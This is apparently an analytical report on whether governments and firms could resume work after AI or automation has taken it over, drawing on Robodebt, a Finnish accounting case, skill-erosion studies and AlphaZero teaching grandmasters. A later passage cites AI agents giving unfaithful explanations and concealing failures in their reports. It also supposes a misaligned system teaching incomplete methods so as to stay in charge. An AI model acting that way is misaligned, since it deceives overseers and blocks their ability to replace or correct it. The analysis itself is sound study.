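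Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had joined the public service in 1984, says in the 7am podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt* (2025) that checking the record sometimes took thirty seconds. She also describes work that is harder to reduce to a few instructions. Officers asked why a discrepancy had arisen and read the letters Centrelink had sent, because its own procedures often caused the mistake. They cancelled debts when they could see the person had not meant to deceive anyone, and they avoided averaging income whenever they could. Judging whether someone's explanation is honest takes practice, and a manual could only partly teach it.

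Even so, Taylor could put much of what she knew into words. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, she began warning her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that averaging could create false debts. She later wrote to the head of the department, explained the problem for hours on a conference call with two of the head's staff, and came away thinking they had not listened. In Collins's terms, the part she could explain was relational knowledge. She is a single witness, and the podcast is openly on her side, but the inquiry obtained her emails, so her account doesn't depend on memory alone.

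The inquiry recommended that the agency that now runs Centrelink consult frontline staff properly when designing new programmes, which would bring out knowledge like Taylor's. It also suggested an internal college to teach staff the skills their jobs require.

At the time, the Ombudsman's report was more favourable to the scheme. Glenn accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. He noted that about 20 percent of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing, a similar share to that under the old process. But that comparison is little evidence of whether the other 80 percent were told the right amount, and it leaves out everyone who never replied. The Commission later counted the Ombudsman's office among the safeguards that had failed to obstruct the scheme.

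Robodebt is weaker evidence about modern AI. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission described a system of business rules that could not go beyond "specific and defined action". A current language model could probably read a file and notice that someone had worked for only half the year, but the same failure could still happen if its designers did not give it the file or told it to treat silence as agreement.

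Taylor had retired in July 2017, and when the scheme collapsed the department still had people who remembered how to check a case, but far too few of them. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 19 years to examine one file for each of the 381,000 people who received refunds. They never had to attempt this, because the government expected to lose in court and refunded them all. The government had already brought in many temporary staff to answer enquiries when the online system failed, and Glenn found that people in the service centres did not always know how the system worked. Even a check that can be written as three instructions is hard to resume when there is many times more work than the old staff could handle.

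### Sorting government work

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish two kinds of law, which helps identify the tasks people could restart from the files. Some laws have an if/then form, where certain facts lead to a certain result. Others name the interests an official must weigh and leave the weighing to the official. If/then laws are easier to turn into software, and for the same reason they should be easier to teach to new staff.

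It also matters whether officials receive the facts on a form or have to find them and decide whom to believe. Some work also depends on how another person responds, so no file can contain all of it. The table lists tasks roughly from the most codified to the most tacit.

| Task | What rules and files can settle | What they leave to judgment | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing a standard payment | Who qualifies, and for how much | Little, except in appeals | Mostly codified |
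| Checking a discrepancy in declared income | Which records to check and whom to ask | Whether an explanation is believable | More codified than tacit |
| Assessing a difficult tax return | How to treat each kind of income | Which accounts look wrong | Mixed |
| Drafting law | Layout, standard wording, links to existing law | What ministers really want, and how courts will read a clause | Mixed, leaning towards tacit |
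| Inspection | The standards a site must meet | Where to look, and what people are hiding | Mostly tacit |
| Child protection | Legal grounds, deadlines, required visits | Whether a child is safe at home | Mostly tacit |
| Negotiation | The government's mandate and past agreements | What the other side would accept | Mostly tacit |

The evidence is best for the first two rows. The Dutch grants office moved its ordinary cases into software and kept a few officials for objections, so even this codified work had a less codified part that somebody had to practise. Robodebt supports the second row, though the Commission was investigating a scandal, not measuring skill.

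A child protection worker has to act for a child's welfare with incomplete facts and a family that may be frightened or lying. A mistake can leave a child in danger or break up a safe home. Written procedures can ensure that somebody visits, but not that the visitor correctly interprets a family's silence. Inspectors face a milder version of the same problem. The Spanish inspectors' difficulties with SALER show that a person still has to interpret a tool's warnings, but they don't show how long an inspector takes to learn the job.

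Research on diplomacy gives some support to the idea that negotiation depends on unwritten judgment. Bartels (2018), in *Policy as Practice*, reviews work that treats diplomacy as a customary way of settling disputes, which suggests that much of what diplomats know is collective tacit knowledge. A new diplomat can read every past agreement and still miss a refusal that everyone else in the room has understood.

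Drafting law is the hardest kind of work to classify. A new drafter has centuries of statutes to learn from, and so has more to copy than a new inspector does. But the statute book contains few of the rejected drafts or the reasons for rejecting them. In *Working for Policy*, Colebatch, Hoppe and Noordegraaf observe that people seem to learn policy work on the job. Their observation covers many kinds of policy work, so it is at most a hint about drafting.

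A task can also move up or down the table when lawmakers change the rules. Student grants depended heavily on officials' judgment until the government rewrote the law to remove it. A government that had lost its experienced staff could likewise replace a benefit that depends on claimants' circumstances with a flat payment that new clerks could administer within weeks. People would then be running the function again, but some claimants with unusual needs would be worse off than under the old benefit.

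The placement of the lower rows rests mainly on reasoning about the work. A proper test would give newcomers the files and manuals for a task and compare their decisions with those of experienced officials, using cases whose outcomes were already known. This would be fairly easy for payments but much harder for child protection, where nobody learns what would have happened to a child if the decision had gone the other way.

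## What have people been able to do when automation was taken away?

Organisations seldom check whether their staff could still do a job that a machine does for them. Sometimes they find out by accident, when they withdraw the machine for another reason. In 2015 a Finnish company replaced a program that had done a difficult part of its accounting for years. The new program did not do that work, and the accountants found that they no longer knew how to do it themselves.

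Researchers led by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, then at Aalto University in Finland, learned of this by chance. In November 2016, while they were interviewing the company's staff about automation in general, some experienced accountants told them that they were struggling. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) draws on 18 interviews with 16 people. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds follow-up interviews, the last in 2020, for a total of 25.

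### A program that did everything

The work was fixed-asset accounting. A company's fixed assets are the things it keeps for years, such as buildings, machinery and cars, and accountants spread the cost of each one over its working life, which is called depreciation. Finnish companies may enter depreciation in their accounts before they claim it for tax, so somebody has to record the difference, which otherwise becomes hard to trace. Suppose a company deducts €20,000 a year for a machine in its accounts but claims only €15,000 for tax. The difference is €5,000 after one year and €10,000 after two. The law and the tax office give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly from experience.

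The program needed only the price of each asset and the method of depreciation to do the calculations and fill in a form identical to the tax office's. It also supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask, and one accountant recalled pasting them directly into her replies. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports, but they came to submit them without checking. The program could display the reasoning behind its figures, but they rarely looked at it.

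The company had taken some steps to preserve the skill. It appointed one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside training and then taught the others. But another accountant admitted that she often stopped listening in these sessions because the program already contained the new rules.

Managers removed the program because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. The accountants asked for certain features in the new system but could not list everything the old one did, because it did some things without their knowledge. The managers left out one function they thought was a luxury, which turned out to record the differences between accounts and tax. The key user disliked the decision to remove the program and left soon afterwards.

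The tax agency and the company's clients then began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences, and one accountant said it took a year to notice. A client asked how it could trust the company's figures. The company had to hire consultants from the program's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the tax reports.

The researchers gave the company a pseudonym and described it as a medium-sized Finnish IT firm in 2018 and as an international accounting firm based in Northern Europe in 2023. It is clearly the same company, since both papers have the same pseudonym, nearly 1,000 employees and many of the same quotations. Both labels fit, because the company developed digital business services and also kept other companies' books. The papers also differ on how long the staff used the program, which matters more for judging how quickly they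 lost the skill. The 2018 paper gives over a decade, and the 2023 paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. Seven years is probably more accurate because the 2023 paper includes a more detailed history of the company's systems.

### Two years of relearning

The accountants relearned the work in several ways at once. They read the tax rules and the old program's manual. They could still open old client records in the program, so they compared its results with their own calculations. They also copied its tax forms into spreadsheets and worked backwards to find its method, which was possible partly because the program applied tax rules that people had written. They solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals for future staff. The company ran workshops and sent them on chamber of commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. It also bought help with the hardest cases.

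By the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so we don't know whether or when they returned to their old standard. The company later automated some of the repetitive steps again, but expected its staff to understand those steps.

Like the team that remade Fogbank, the accountants could turn to people who knew what good work looked like. The head of their unit and the supplier's consultants were all experts in the work. Other people in Finland had gone on doing fixed-asset accounting, so the company suffered organisational forgetting but no generational loss. Outsiders also noticed the company's mistakes. A tax office that took its assessments back from an AI system would have a weaker check, because people would complain if they were charged too much but probably not if they were charged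 too little.

Lost skill caused only part of the trouble. The new system also did less than the old one, so even a fully skilled team would have had to do more by hand and spend more hours on the work. One accountant who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she resented.

### How the skill slipped away unnoticed

The accountants had seen no danger in relying on the program while it worked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this with a model made of feedback loops, in which an effect comes back to strengthen its own cause:

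1. Fixed-asset accounting is slow and tiresome, so accountants hand it to the program, which makes their work easier at once.
2. The program makes very few mistakes, so they become complacent, assuming that all is well without looking.
3. They pay less attention. They stop following the calculations, keeping up with the law and checking the results.
4. Their skill fades, so the work would now be harder to do by hand than before, and the program becomes more attractive still.

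Practice would also have made the work easier, since experienced accountants are faster, but that would have taken a long time. In a second loop, the program improved the company's performance, so managers saw no reason to insist on training, and the accountants' attention fell further. The program's built-in explanations may also have done some harm, because accountants who knew they could look something up were more comfortable not doing so.

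The loops are a plausible explanation, but the evidence for them is limited. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves, and they were describing events from memory. Practising accountants who reviewed the model found that it made sense, but that does not establish that every step happens as the diagram shows. Research on other workers supports the step from reliance to inattention. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

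The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its human operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. The Finnish company kept its accountants responsible for the reports, but by 2015 they would have been unlikely to recognise one of the program's errors.

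Mitchell and colleagues think the same irony applies to AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers often have the user approve each important step. Users who receive many of these requests stop reading them closely, and even experienced programmers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. The paper argues from other people's research and contains no new measurements. But it suggests that an office could not maintain its officials' skills merely by having them approve an AI system's decisions.

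### Losing a skill and never acquiring one

One of the Finnish accountants had done fixed-asset accounting by hand before the program arrived but had forgotten how, while another had never done it by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguished these cases in 2018 but called both "skill erosion" in 2023.

The difference matters for taking work back, because a person who never had a skill needs a teacher as well as practice. When an AI system first takes over a function, most of the staff will have done the work themselves. As they retire, people who have only ever seen the system do it will replace them. Research on skill decay, such as the studies of people who stopped practising for months, does not cover these newcomers.

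The best-known recent study of a lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared Polish endoscopists' results before and after they began using AI to help spot adenomas. In the examinations they still did without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, according to Yao, which means they were missing about a fifth of the patients they would previously have caught.

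These doctors could do the work before the AI arrived, so the study measures a loss in performance. But it is an observational study that compared two periods without assigning doctors to use AI or not, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the fall. The doctors may also have grown used to the computer drawing their eye to a growth, and become less attentive without becoming less able. If so, they might recover quickly once they worked entirely without it. The fall in the detection rate cannot settle this, because the rate was measured while AI was still in use for other patients.

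There is more experimental evidence on people who never acquire a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. They had to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. One group could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, and the other had only the documentation and web search.

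Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just used. The Decoder reports that the AI group scored around 50 percent and the other group around 65 percent. Anthropic calls the gap 17 percent, or nearly two letter grades. The AI group had finished the task in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the result.

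How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65 percent or more, about as well as people without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

A quiz taken minutes after a half-hour task is weak evidence about careers, since the participants who let AI write their code might have learned the library later, when they needed it. Longer studies have had similar results but also have weaknesses. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment by Jošt and colleagues (2024) in which 32 undergraduates spent ten weeks learning React, a tool for building web pages, and reports that the students who relied more on AI learned less. That is a correlation,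 and students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested secondary-school pupils in mathematics. Yao reports that pupils who practised with an ordinary version of ChatGPT got 48 percent better grades on the practice problems but did 17 percent worse in an exam without AI. Another group, who practised with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, also did better in practice but did no worse in the exam. The harm therefore depended on whether pupils still had to work out the answers.

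Robotic surgery shows how a change in the way people work can unintentionally give learners less practice. With a robot, an expert surgeon controls the whole operation from a console and needs less help from a trainee. Matthew Beane (2019) found that the approved way of learning surgery stopped working, and that some trainees came up with their own ways to learn.

### When people did better without the AI than before

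Other studies found no such harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in a study that Yao summarises, looked at a call centre that gave its staff an AI assistant to help them answer customers' chats. When the assistant went down, the workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned something from it. Such outages are close to a real withdrawal because nobody had prepared the workers for them, but they don't show what people can do after months without the tool.

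In a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that the lawyers drafted better with AI. In a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them scored either poorly or well. Autor and colleagues think that AI helped some juniors learn and replaced learning for others. The seniors may have been able to learn from the AI's drafts because they already knew what a good draft looked like.

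Yao also examined eight years of practice records from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve problems and compete. Because the records do not show who used AI, Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs gained about 18 fewer rating points after the release of ChatGPT, roughly 6 percent of the average gain.

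That result is hard to interpret, because someone who solves problems at the first attempt may simply be good at them, and because nobody supervises the site's contests. The second part of the study is easier to interpret because it looks at users who went on to the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which bans AI and supervises its contestants. Among those who had joined Codeforces since AI tools became available, a bigger move towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, though the association fell just short of statistical significance. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, had already removed people who let AI do their practice for them.

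The table shows which kind of loss each study could detect, and how the researchers saw people working without the automation.

| Study | People | Lost or never acquired? | Evidence of work without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Finnish accountants | Both | Staff memories of the years after the program went |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Polish endoscopists | Lost | Examinations done without AI, before and after it arrived |
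| Shen and Tamkin | Mostly junior programmers | Never acquired | Quiz minutes after the task |
| Jošt and colleagues | Undergraduates | Never acquired | Skill gained over ten weeks |
| Bastani and colleagues | School pupils | Never acquired | Exam without AI |
| Autor and colleagues | Patent lawyers | Lost for seniors, never acquired for juniors | Later drafting task |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Call-centre staff | Lost | Outages |
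| Yao | Contest programmers | Never acquired | Supervised contest |

The favourable results come mostly from people who kept doing the work themselves, with help from AI. The call-centre staff still dealt with the customers, and the lawyers were still responsible for their drafts. People whose work had been handed over to AI would be more like the Finnish accountants, or the pupils who copied their answers. The favourable studies are therefore a poor guide to what officials could do after an AI system had made their decisions for years.

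The discouraging studies do not settle the question either. Most lasted only weeks or months, and none measured how long people took to regain the skill, or learn it for the first time, once they had to work without automation. That time matters more for taking work back than a low score on the first day. Only the Finnish case gives even a rough estimate, based on a few people in one company.

Some studies cannot distinguish losing a skill from never having had it. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52 to 96 percent. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 48 percent got the right answer, but people's belief that they were right was about 35 percentage points higher. The survey had no comparison group,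 and Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that six months is too short to reveal long-term changes in skill or recovery. The survey still suggests that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they could manage without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives one reason better evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people, but they show how people apply skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

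### Organisations that lost an AI system

Nobody seems to have studied an organisation that lost access to an AI system in 2025 or 2026 and had to carry on without it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) examines what happens to institutions after they withdraw AI. It uses the term "capability debris" for the human judgment that an organisation has lost and does not get back when it switches the system off. It draws partly on the Finnish case, so it is not independent evidence.

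The two withdrawals Frimpong describes in detail are older. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool for scoring job applicants, which it abandoned because the tool marked down women. Recruiters had looked at its scores but had not relied on them alone. Frimpong found no independently verified account of how well they judged applicants afterwards, and he treats that gap as a finding because journalists had covered the tool's bias thoroughly.

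The other case, whose consequences are far better documented, is the algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The system was no longer in use by then, but compensation was slow, and in 2021 the government had paid fewer than half of the recognised victims. This is evidence of how long an institution can take to repair the damage after withdrawing a system, but it does not show whether the officials could still tell an honest claim from a fraudulent one.

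A company may also not want outsiders to know that its staff have lost essential skills, because the news could damage its reputation, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out. They heard about the Finnish case only because they were already there asking about something else. The published record may therefore be missing some of the worst failures, and probably also the easy recoveries, which nobody would have thought worth writing about.

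## What if the AI system's way of working was never known to any person?

The Finnish accountants could work out the old program's method because people had written the rules it applied. Developers instead train current AI systems on examples, and each system develops a way of working that nobody specified and that may be unlike anything people did before. If such a system had run a tax office for forty years, there might be no human method inside it to recover.

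In the weapons case, a skill disappears with the last people who had it. In the tax office, the system that people wanted to replace would still use the skill every day, but nobody could retrain in it because no person had ever known it. Fogbank is a small precedent from weapons history. Its original makers depended on an impurity they did not know about, although people had worked out the rest of the process themselves.

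The office would be better off in one respect than a country whose weapons designers had all died, because engineers can store a copy of an AI system, run it on as many cases as they like and inspect its internal calculations. People who wanted the work back could therefore try to learn the system's method. They could also return to the old human method or devise a new one.

### Returning to the old human method

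Going back to the old method might fail, even though it once worked and seems the safest course. Suppose the office had kept its manuals, training courses and old case files with the officials' notes. New staff might learn to assess a return just as officials did forty years earlier and still be unable to run the office, because so much around the method had changed.

The law might no longer suit work done by people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems draft and interpret legislation, the rules could become too complex for people to follow without AI help. The Dutch student grants law of 1986 suited the computer, but clerks could apply it easily too. They might be unable to apply a law written for a current AI system, since it could include thousands of exceptions that the system could handle but no official would remember.

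The caseload might have grown too. Suppose 200 officials once assessed 100,000 difficult returns a year, or 500 each, and the AI system now examines two million. The office would need 4,000 officials to examine them all by the old method. If it could recruit only 200, it could examine only 5 percent of the returns and would need some way of choosing which.

The old officials also worked from accounts that a person could read. After forty years the office might receive its data directly from banks and shops, and its files might hold a score for each taxpayer but no reason for it. Many taxpayers would have stopped keeping receipts because nobody asked for them, and they would expect an answer in minutes.

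Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls the same difficulty lock-in, meaning that an established choice becomes hard to reverse. He attributes it less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, routines and the need for compatibility with what others use. One of his examples is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. After that, even an engineer with perfect drawings of a locomotive for a wider track would have had fewer and fewer places to run it.

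The records might also be less complete than they looked. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that published science leaves out most of what researchers learn from failure, as well as their tacit knowledge. They cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a program on unpublished records of failed chemical experiments. The program was better than experienced chemists at predicting which conditions would produce a new compound. If government files have the same gap, they will show what officials decided but not which checks they tried and dropped, so new staff would have to repeat the old mistakes. An AI system trained on those files would not contain the old method either, so nobody could recover it by questioning the system.

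No one seems to have documented an office that tried to go back after decades and failed for these reasons, so this is mostly an argument about what is likely. The argument applies least to work such as standard payments, which a person with the current rules can start doing almost at once.

### Four grandmasters and a chess program

The best evidence that people can learn a method from an AI system comes from board games. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at the company tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have and teach them to grandmasters.

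AlphaZero cannot explain its moves in words, so the researchers studied the long lists of numbers it uses internally to represent each chess position. They searched these lists for the simplest patterns that went with particular plans, meaning purposeful sequences of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained something they could not find in human games and if another AI program that had not known the idea could learn and use it.

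For each remaining idea, Schut and colleagues chose positions that illustrated it and turned them into puzzles. Each grandmaster solved a first set, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried a new set based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers published the results as percentages, which correspond to the numbers of puzzles below.

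| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. They were among the strongest players in the world, and one was the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The study's main weakness is that nobody tried the second set of puzzles without first having the lesson. That set may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may also have learned what sort of answer the researchers wanted.

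The grandmasters' comments suggest that at least some of the learning was real. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke a pawn into advancing, and then brought it back to that square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called this "clever" and explained how the advanced pawn weakened the other side. The same grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that idea at first and solved two of four later.

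Teaching another idea, playing for space while behind in material, did not work. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this type before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted the strategies they already knew.

### What Go players did next

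Four people and a few dozen puzzles are too few to show whether a whole profession would learn. The board game Go provides evidence on that scale. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in one game astonished the commentators. Professionals have since trained with programs stronger than they are.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After such programs appeared, players made better moves and more often made moves that nobody had played before. These new moves also tended to be better than earlier novel moves had been.

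A program judged the players, so those who imitated programs would have scored well. That matters little in Go, where the strongest programs beat everyone, but it would matter in an office that doubted its AI system. The study also compares two periods, so other changes in how professionals train could have contributed. It is still good evidence that people kept learning from AI over several years, in ordinary competition.

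Board games are a favourable case for learning from an AI system, because players can see the whole position and the result shows who played better. A tax official works with incomplete facts and may never learn whether an assessment was right. The grandmasters had also spent their lives on the game as people play it, so they could recognise what was new in AlphaZero's idea. In an office that had lost its old skill, the people learning from the system would be beginners, and studies suggest that beginners gain less from learning with AI than experts do.

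Some of a system's ability may be impossible to pass on to people. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero can enter complicated positions because it can calculate so many moves. Human players have limited time and energy, and often choose a safer but slightly worse move. A person who tried to copy AlphaZero exactly would get into positions that only AlphaZero could handle. Similarly, if a tax system compares each return with two million others, officials might fully understand what it does and still be unable to do it themselves.

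### Code that people have not read

Software is another test of whether people can keep up, and in one way it is easier than chess. When an AI system writes a program, it writes in a language that programmers read. People can find out what the program does without searching the system's internal numbers, but only if somebody reads the code.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself and sells Claude as a programming tool, so it has an interest in a high number. The figure also does not measure how much of the code people read before accepting it.

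AI systems could come to write 80 percent of code in two ways. If the total amount of code stayed the same, people would write a fifth of what they used to and have more time to review the rest. If people kept writing as much as before, there would be five times as much code. A programmer who used to spend six hours a week checking colleagues' work would then need thirty, unless AI systems did much of the checking too.

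Mitchell and colleagues write that AI agents produce actions and text faster than people can meaningfully examine them, and that research found experienced developers became mentally distant from the code they were supposed to review. Some took the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and then struggled to find and fix even simple faults.

Code that nobody has read is explicit knowledge that no person has. It is fully written down, so it could not be lost in the way a weapons designer's judgment might be. A team that wanted to take such software back could start reading at any time, but would have to do years of postponed reading at once. They could learn from the code what the program did, but not always why its author chose one approach over another. If an AI system wrote the code, there may be no colleague who remembers the reason.

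### Could the system teach people its method?

People could ask the AI system how it does the work. It could keep a manual as it worked, explain each decision and train the officials who would replace it. Unlike a retired expert, who forgets things and gets tired of questions, it could go through the same example a hundred times. Language models have already put into words some of what expert tutors do without explaining it. A tax office could require the system to explain its methods from the day it took over.

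This is the strongest reason to think the loss would be less serious than in the weapons case, but it depends on the explanations being complete and true. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had led to their actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. Such accounts can be wrong without any intent to deceive, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of a decision the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the calculation behind the decision.

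A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its owners did not intend, would raise a worse problem. If staying in charge served those goals better, the system might leave out an essential step or teach a method that failed in cases the learners had not yet met. The office would be most at risk if it wanted the work back because it no longer trusted the system.

Learners could easily miss a bad lesson. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people often take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and they trust and prefer models that tend to agree with them. A trainee official who had never done the work would have little else to judge the lesson by.

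The chess study suggests a better check. Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero's calculations, rather than asking it to describe them, and tested whether a learner who was taught them did better on new problems. An office could similarly test its trainees on returns they had not seen. If their results fell well short of the system's, the lessons had probably left something out.

Matching the system's answers would not be enough, though, because trainees could also learn its errors. Some test cases would need answers that did not come from the system, such as returns that investigators had examined in full or that a court had ruled on. An office would have to keep collecting these while the system was running, and pay for this even when everything seemed fine.

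A second AI system from another company might help to check the first one's explanations, but the two could share blind spots. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose scientific hypotheses in two fields, and found that the models converged on similar ideas. They attribute this partly to training that rewards answers people find familiar. The experiment tested how models propose ideas, not how they check explanations, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

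### Devising a new method

People may end up with a new method that differs from both the old one and the system's. Go professionals did something like this when they played moves nobody had recorded before, after studying with programs whose calculations they could not reproduce. Whatever people learn from an AI system has to fit human memory and speed, so their method is partly new.

Officials at the tax office might find that a handful of the system's thousands of signals accounted for most of the errors it caught. They could check those signals by hand, use ordinary statistics to choose which returns to examine, and ask lawmakers to abolish the exceptions that only the system could apply. They would probably catch fewer errors than the system did, and somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

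The team that remade Fogbank also ended up with a new process, but the team could test each batch. An office inventing a method needs a similar way to tell good results from bad, and it will make mistakes while it experiments, which in child protection could lead to deaths.

| Way back | What people would need | Main cost | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old human method | Full records, including failures, and enough staff | A much larger payroll, or far fewer cases handled | The law, the data or the caseload has changed too much |
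| AI system's method | A working copy of the system, access to its internals and skilled learners | Research, and years of continued reliance on the system | The method needs a computer's speed, or nobody can trust the lessons |
| New method | Freedom to experiment and independent ways to check results | Mistakes and lower standards while people learn | Nobody can tell whether the new method works |

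An office could combine these. It might use the old method for a few important cases while researchers studied the system and staff tried something new on the rest. It could also run the AI system alongside its officials for some years, if the system was still available and safe to use.

### Would anyone still be able to insist?

All three courses assume that people could decide to take the work back and enforce that decision. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they always could. They argue that governments and markets have served people fairly well partly because both needed people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than voting, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

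If AI systems did the work and kept order, and taxes on their owners' profits funded the state, the state would be under less pressure to answer to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. They also expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take, so skills could decline before those jobs were automated.

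Remedies could make the dependence worse. A government might tax AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then rely on the government for their income while it no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible". On this view, officials who had lost their skill would also have lost their bargaining power, because a strike would do little harm to an office that no longer needed its staff.

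This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet observed a state that runs without its citizens' work. Oil states differ from others in many ways besides their revenue. Australia's Robodebt scheme partly supports the argument, because it removed officers who used to cancel doubtful debts. But the threat of losing in court ended the scheme, and people still ran the courts. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the danger lies in AI systems taking over many institutions at once, so that none is left to correct the others.

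*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described very rough notes posted online, objects that there is less reason to act now on a problem that develops slowly, because people will have time to understand it and could respond as it emerges, with help from AI much more capable than today's. The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned systems could be good, because human officials are often selfish or incompetent, and that refusing to do so might be a serious mistake.

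The point about time is weaker for skills than for most social problems because, as in the example of the fifty designers, the last chance to train successors can pass before a shortage is obvious. People who waited for clear signs of trouble would then depend on the kind of AI help they had begun to doubt. The point about good systems is a reason not to take work back, but it is a much weaker reason to give up the ability to do so, since a government might be mistaken about how well aligned its systems were.

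The same critic grants that ordinary citizens could lose most of their influence, but expects the few people who own the AI companies or lead governments to keep theirs. If so, people could still take the work back, but only if those few wanted it.

Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind describe only forces that push in one direction and treat the public as onlookers. He thinks people resist technologies that threaten them, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, because their laws and institutions differ. Some countries would then still have people who did the work themselves and could teach others, just as the Finnish company could hire consultants.

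These replies make a permanent, worldwide loss less likely, but they do little for a single country that has already lost the skill. Jedlička himself accepts that early choices about AI could become locked in and that machine-breaking usually had short-lived effects. Kulveit and colleagues add that countries that hold back may fall behind those that do not, which would leave fewer places where people still know how to do the work.

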